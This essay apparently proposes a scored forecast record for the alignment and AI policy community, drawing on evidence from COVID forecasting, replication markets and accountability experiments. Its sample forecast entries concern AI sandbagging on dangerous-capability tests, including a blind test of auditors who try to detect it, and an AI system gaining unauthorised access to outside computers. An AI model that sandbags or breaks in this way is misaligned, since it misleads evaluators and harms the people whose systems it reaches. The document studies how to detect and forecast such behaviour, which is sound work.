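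Scoring changed how the Hub combined forecasts and which ones the CDC published. The Hub first averaged the forecasts, but a few extreme submissions distorted the result, so it switched to the median in July 2020. The CDC warned readers not to rely on the case forecasts for the timing of rapid changes, and later stopped publishing them. Both changes came within about two years, which would have been impossible if outcomes had taken a decade to arrive. It is less clear whether the modellers became more accurate, because each wave differed from the one before and a worse score could just mean that the month was harder to predict.

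### Which findings will replicate

Social scientists have tested whether their colleagues can tell sound findings from unsound ones. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, usually with much larger samples. Thirteen (62%) again found a significant effect in the same direction. Across all 21, the effects were on average about half as large as the originals. One finding that failed to replicate was that looking at a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker* makes people less religious.

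Before the results were known, about 200 researchers answered a survey and traded on a prediction market. Market prices implied that 63% of the studies would replicate, and survey answers implied 61%. Both also ranked the individual studies well, with a correlation of 0.84 between market prices and outcomes. Michael Gordon and colleagues later pooled four projects of this kind, covering 103 findings, and reported that the markets' predictions were correct 73% of the time.

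This is some of the best evidence for Hanson's old complaint. Researchers as a group knew a good deal about which results were weak, but peer review had not collected that knowledge before two of the most prestigious journals published the papers.

A much larger project, the US defence research agency's SCORE programme, set out to give confidence scores to thousands of claims. At its start, participants expected replication rates ranging from 42% in psychology and education to 58% in economics. SCORE's teams have since repeated studies from 164 papers across the social and behavioural sciences, and about half replicated, so participants' general expectation was about right.

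Cancer researchers did much worse than the psychologists. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* surveyed them on five attempts to repeat laboratory studies, all of which failed. Their average Brier score for predicting whether the new result would be statistically significant was 0.55, the same as if everyone had given each attempt a 74% chance of significance. Five studies are too few to judge a whole field, but a cancer researcher who inferred from the psychologists' success that scientists can generally spot weak findings would have been badly misled.

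Psychologists have changed their practices a great deal since large replication projects began reporting failures. Hundreds of journals now offer to accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. The failures seem to have been the main cause of these changes, though the forecasts showed that colleagues could already see the problem.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability, in which people expected to explain their judgements to someone else. Accountability improved thinking only under certain conditions. People became more self-critical if they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and whose views they did not know. They tended to agree with the audience if they knew what it thought, and looked for ways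 to defend what they had said if they had already committed themselves.

Both failures are familiar from economics and from Tetlock's earlier study of experts. They would also be a danger in AI, where many researchers have spent years defending a public position on timelines or risk. Scoring is more likely to work on new questions where researchers have not yet taken sides.

Lerner and Tetlock also found that holding people accountable for how they reached a decision, rather than for how it turned out, helped. Outcomes depend partly on luck, and people who expect to be judged by results may stick with a failing plan, hoping to rescue it. This suggests that scoring forecasts by their outcomes could make them worse.

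A longer experiment, reported in 2017 by Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, had a different result. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Some were judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, some on the quality of their reasoning, some on both, and a control group on neither. All three accountable groups did better than the control group. People judged on accuracy did better than people judged on reasoning, and the gap widened over time.

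The earlier experiments had mostly been short, so participants had little chance to learn from their results. In a tournament with many questions, luck matters less and participants get more feedback. People judged on their reasoning, however, wrote explanations that helped others forecast more accurately. Those judged on both reasoning and accuracy were more accurate than those judged on reasoning alone, and shared knowledge better than those judged on accuracy alone.

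This experiment is the most direct evidence that accountability can improve forecasts, but the forecasters were volunteers who answered questions that closed within months. None had a career, a theory or a research budget that depended on the answers, so the experiment could not show how people with those interests would respond to accountability.

The quality of reasoning is also hard to judge. The US intelligence standards mostly assess reasoning, by requiring analysts to describe their sources and consider alternatives. An editorial, *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describes an experiment by Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues in which individual raters applied these standards so inconsistently that it took at least three of them to produce a reliable assessment. Even reliable raters could be enforcing bad rules. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*,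 Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that the agencies adopted many of their rules on the authority of respected insiders, without testing them, and that some may make analysis worse. To find out which ones, the agencies would have to score analysts' forecasts and compare the results of those who follow a rule with the results of those who don't.

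## What a forecast record for alignment and AI policy would contain

The main expert panels on AI forecast its capabilities and adoption much more than alignment research or the effects of policy. Murphy and colleagues sort the questions on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) into inputs (such as investment and electricity), capabilities, adoption, effects on society, and broad scenarios, with no category for alignment research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a typical survey, which covered a programming benchmark, junior hiring, company valuations and data centres. The AI Digest's 2025 survey reached more people in AI safety, but it also had no questions about alignment methods or the effects of policy.

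LEAP's survey in May and June 2026 included a question closer to policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them. The answers show whether experts expect governments to act, but not what they expect a restriction to achieve.

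In 2026 CaML, an alignment group, ran monthly polls on disputed questions and gave one to 15 alignment researchers first. Respondents stated their confidence in claims, for example that safety benchmarks would become useless within about two years. One reader objected that his answer could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on whether "useless" applied to 90% of benchmarks or 99.9%. He suggested making each question precise enough for Metaculus. A member of the group agreed that the level of detail mattered but worried that adding more would put people off.

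Metaculus has a collection of AI safety questions, but anyone can answer them, so the results don't show what alignment researchers believe. A record for the field would need precise questions and a known set of people answering them.

### Members and question writers

The organisers would have to decide who counts as the community before they see any forecasts. They could invite everyone who has published two alignment papers at listed venues in the past three years, or worked full time on alignment for a year at a listed organisation. AI policy researchers would need a separate list, because a joint median would hide any disagreement between the two groups.

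LEAP's median forecast cannot represent the beliefs of either the alignment community or the AI policy community. About 28% of its first respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited, so Murphy and colleagues gave them about a third as much weight as other respondents. They counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. This weighting is sensible for a survey of AI experts in general, and it barely changed the results, but a record of the alignment community's beliefs has to give these respondents more weight.

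Researchers in the field are best placed to propose questions, since they know which results would change their minds. An editor with no stake in the answers should write the final wording. Precise wording can be hard to achieve. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* set out to forecast whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, but found many of the commitments too vague to judge. Anthropic, for example, had promised security that made it "unlikely" for attackers without state backing to steal a model, without defining "unlikely". The editor should also check how each draft question would resolve in near misses, such as a government order that arrives just after a model's release.

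### Collecting, publishing and reviewing

To limit copying, members would submit their forecasts and a short explanation before seeing anyone else's. LEAP collects forecasts without group discussion, partly because debate in the 2022 tournament had settled so little. The explanations from LEAP's experts average 92 words, so asking members for a paragraph seems realistic.

The organisers would then publish the median, the range containing the middle half of the answers, and separate medians for AI company employees, academics and staff of non-profits. They could also list each person's forecasts under a permanent code number, so readers could follow a forecaster for years without knowing their name. Forecasters who wanted credit for a good record could reveal their codes.

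Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, provides an example from another field. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and AI systems side by side. It keeps resolved and cancelled questions on the page, so failed forecasts remain visible. For six events, it also publishes a second expert figure that corrects for the experts' pessimism. An alignment record could add such a correction once it had enough results, as long as it still showed the original figure.

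Asking the same people again, as LEAP did with its question about AI's importance, matters more than asking often. Monthly surveys risk losing those people. The number of experts who completed LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by 4% between the second and third. If the 4% loss continued every month and nobody joined, about half as many experts would complete the twelfth survey as completed the first. Two surveys a year would probably be enough for questions that take a year or more to resolve.

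Someone also has to explain the forecasts that failed. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility has a legal duty to explain its own, but nobody in a loose research community has that job. When a question opens, the editor could name two members, one who forecast above the median and one who forecast below it, to write a review if the group gave less than a 20% probability to what happened. Choosing them in advance prevents anyone from picking a sympathetic reviewer later.

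Reviewers will sometimes find nothing wrong, since unlikely events do happen. They should therefore look for a mistaken assumption that affected several forecasts before they blame the reasoning behind any single forecast.

### Three sample entries

Two of the sample entries below concern sandbagging, which is when an AI deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. If a model can hide its ability to help with hacking or biological weapons, a company might release it without the necessary safeguards. The first entry is about whether a technique can catch this behaviour.

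| Entry 1 | An alignment technique |
|---|---|
| Question | How well will auditors who can inspect a model's internal activity detect sandbagging in the first qualifying blind test? |
| Dates | Forecasts close on 31 January 2027. The test team must publish its results by 31 December 2028. |
| Qualifying test | One team takes a language model released in 2026 or later, makes 40 versions and trains 20 of them to sandbag on a test of hacking or biology. It publishes its plan beforehand. A separate team examines the versions without knowing how many sandbag. |
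| Pass | The auditors identify at least 16 of the 20 sandbagging versions and wrongly accuse at most two of the others. |
| Fail | The auditors miss either target. |
| No test | Nobody publishes a qualifying test in time. |
| Judge | The editor. If either team objects, three people named in January 2027 decide by majority. |

An auditor who tossed a coin for each version would identify 16 or more of the sandbagging versions only 0.6% of the time, and would almost never do so while making two or fewer false accusations.

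The separate outcome for "no test" distinguishes doubts about the technique from doubts about whether anyone will try it. A researcher who gives 30% to a pass, 20% to a fail and 50% to no test thinks the auditors have a 60% chance of passing if a test takes place. A yes-or-no question would record only the 30%, which could also come from someone who expects a test but doubts the technique.

The next entry asks whether models sandbag when nobody has made them do it.

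| Entry 2 | An observed behaviour |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a model released in 2027 sandbag on a test of dangerous abilities without anyone having instructed or deliberately trained it to? |
| Dates | Forecasts close on 31 January 2027. Reports count if they appear by 30 June 2028. |
| Yes | The developer, METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute reports both that the model scored at least 20 percentage points below its result on the same tasks under other conditions, and that its written reasoning or internal activity showed it was aiming for a lower score. |
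| Exclusions | Open refusals, faulty test equipment, and models that researchers trained to sandbag as an experiment. |
| Near misses | A test before release counts if the company later releases that model. A report that meets only one of the two conditions does not count, but the editor lists it. |
| Void | Fewer than two of the named evaluators publish sandbagging tests of models released in 2027. |
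| Judge | As in entry 1. |

Without the rule for voiding the question, a "no" might mean only that nobody had looked. Even with the rule, a "no" would be less reassuring if the auditors in entry 1 had failed, because the models might have sandbagged without anyone noticing.

The last entry concerns a policy proposal that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined in November 2026. It would require an AI company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The delay could give people time to find dangerous behaviour in the model before it affects the successor.

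| Entry 3 | A conditional forecast on policy |
|---|---|
| Condition | On 31 December 2027 a US federal law is in force that makes companies wait at least 60 days between completing a model that the law classes as much stronger and using it for research or engineering on a successor. |
| Exclusions | Voluntary promises, executive orders and state laws. |
| Outcome | During 2028 or 2029, an AI system that a US developer is testing or using internally gains unauthorised access to another organisation's computers. |
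| Developers covered | The five US companies that Epoch AI's data show to have trained models with the most computing power by the end of 2027. |
| Evidence | The developer, the other organisation or a government agency confirms the break-in publicly by 30 June 2030. Otherwise the outcome is "no". |
| Forecasts | The chance of the condition, the chance of the outcome if the condition holds, and the chance if it does not. |
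| Later changes | If Congress repeals the law after 2027, the forecast that assumed the law still counts. |
| Judge | As in entry 1. |

### What a conditional forecast can show

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a break-in at 30% with the law and 45% without it. If the law is not in force at the end of 2027, the organisers will score the 45% and discard the 30%, because nobody will observe what would have happened under the law.

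The scoring therefore gives forecasters little reason to be careful about a condition they don't expect. Suppose another researcher believes the chance of a break-in with the law is 40%, but says 10% to make the law look effective. If the law is in force, this adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the expected Brier score. But if the law has only a 5% chance of being in force, the expected penalty for exaggerating is only 0.0045.

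The forecasts must at least be consistent. Someone who gives a 30% chance of a break-in with the law, a 45% chance without it, and a 10% chance that the law passes must put the overall chance of a break-in at 43.5%. Karger and colleagues checked for this kind of consistency when they surveyed economists and AI specialists about AI's economic effects, and they invited people with inconsistent forecasts to revise them.

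Even honest and consistent forecasts may not show what the law would do, for the same reason that forecasts of deaths with and without a mask rule may not show what masks do. Imagine 100 possible versions of 2027, 50 of which include an alarming AI accident. Congress passes the law in 30 of those 50 and in 5 of the others. Without the law, the chance of a later break-in is 50% after an accident and 20% otherwise. The law reduces each risk by a fifth, to 40% and 16%.

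A break-in occurs in about 13 of the 35 versions with the law (37%), compared with 19 of the 65 without it (29%). A well-informed forecaster should therefore give a higher chance of a break-in if the law passes, even though the law always reduces the risk. A legislator who read the two forecasts as a measure of the law's effect would wrongly vote against it.

The same caution applies to LEAP's forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid until 2030, and 2% if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute says its conditional questions "partially" identify the extra risk from rapid progress. Rapid progress might coincide with fiercer competition between countries, for example, which could itself be dangerous.

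Organisers could also ask forecasters to estimate a policy's causal effect directly, as in the study of COVID-19 policies. In their economic survey, Karger and colleagues asked how six policies would affect economic growth and labour force participation. They also asked whether respondents supported each policy, so readers can check whether people predict better results from the policies they like. Nobody can score these causal estimates, so the organisers should keep them separate from the scored forecasts.

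### The cost in time and money

LEAP recorded a median time of 44 minutes for experts to answer five or six questions. This is probably an underestimate, because the timer stopped when people left the page to look something up. Superforecasters took 90 minutes. Two surveys of similar length a year would take 200 members about 290 hours in total at the experts' pace, or 600 at the superforecasters'.

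LEAP pays experts $166.67 per survey. At that rate, paying members would cost about $67,000 a year. Writing, checking and resolving the questions would probably cost more. With two full-time staff at an assumed $150,000 each, the total would be about $367,000 a year.

Recruiting 200 members could be harder than paying them. Of the roughly 4,000 specialists on LEAP's lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. Longer surveys seem to attract even fewer people. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour to complete a survey that took eight hours on average, and only 147 of the 4,866 they contacted (about 3%) finished it. If the alignment and policy lists contained 1,500 people in total, a 7% response rate would supply only 105 members. The response rate might be higher in this field because people would be answering questions about their own work. In 2021, 38% of the safety researchers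 Rob Bensinger contacted replied to his short survey.

### Whether AI could keep the record

AI systems could answer the same questions much more cheaply. In autumn 2025, the builders of the top 15 bots in a Metaculus tournament spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, updating forecasts on 12 questions every week would cost under $900 a year.

The best of these systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far too small a lead to rule out luck. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. A 20-point lead means that the bots gave roughly 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.25% less. Four of the ten professionals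 still beat every individual bot.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. (He works with one of the companies that build them.)

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a separate test called ForecastBench. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had already urged caution about such comparisons because the human forecasts all date from 2024, the AI systems answer different questions, and so many systems take part that one may win by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human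 forecasts age, and it planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026.

A more serious problem for alignment questions is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on half of its questions. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries were less accurate than the price they had received, and that none was clearly more accurate after correcting for multiple comparisons. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess (Epoch AI), ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it.

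Those baseline models lack the search tools that the best systems use, so 51.5 understates what AI can do. But few alignment questions have a market price for an AI to start from. Conditional forecasts are also largely untested, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) puts them first on its list of remaining challenges.

Even a perfect AI forecaster could not replace the researchers, because its forecasts would not show what they believed, but it could help others judge them. Suppose the median researcher gave 10% to an outcome that then happened, while an AI system using public information on the same day gave it 60%. The researchers could not easily claim that nobody could have predicted it.

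The organisers should therefore publish AI forecasts as a separate group. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives another reason to keep both human and AI forecasts. The AI system it describes was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, which suggests that they made different mistakes. The organisers should use systems built on several companies' models, since many questions would concern the behaviour of those companies and their products.

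### What opponents would still reject

Someone who thinks collective forecasts mislead could accept every rule above and still object to the choice of questions. None of the three sample questions is about whether AI will kill everyone, although that fear is why the alignment community's beliefs matter to governments. If the organisers add that question, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities applies fully. If they leave it out, the community could build a good record on sandbagging and then use that credibility to support claims that the record does not cover.

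The tests could also distort research. A team might develop a method that passes entry 1 by recognising the traces that deliberate training leaves in a model. The method might miss a model that had started sandbagging on its own. Funders who treated a pass as proof that the method works would be worse informed than those who had read the arguments about it.

The best-informed people may not take part. Employees of leading AI companies made up 18% of the experts LEAP invited but only 8% of its first respondents. Some of them may know unpublished results that they are not free to use. Giving more weight to the employees who respond can correct for their low numbers, but it can't add what the missing employees know.

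Individuals can also register their own forecasts, with reasons, on a public site, which is easier because nobody has to define the community or calculate a median. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* quotes two such forecasts from before ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median date of 2034 for artificial general intelligence, arguing that transformative AI would probably arrive within about five years if a limited further increase in computing power was enough to produce it. Another forecaster gave 2072, based on how long researchers had been trying without success. Readers can compare the two methods as evidence comes in. But like the Olympiad bet, these forecasts show only what the individuals who made them thought.

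If there is an aggregate forecast, a minority statement beside it would answer some of the complaints about false agreement. Any five members could attach 200 words and their own probability. LEAP already publishes examples of the reasoning behind high and low forecasts. On the Millennium Prize question, one mathematician wrote in 2025 that current systems did not seem able to do such creative work at all. The panel's median did not convey that view. After the proofs of 2026, readers can reread the explanation to see where it failed.
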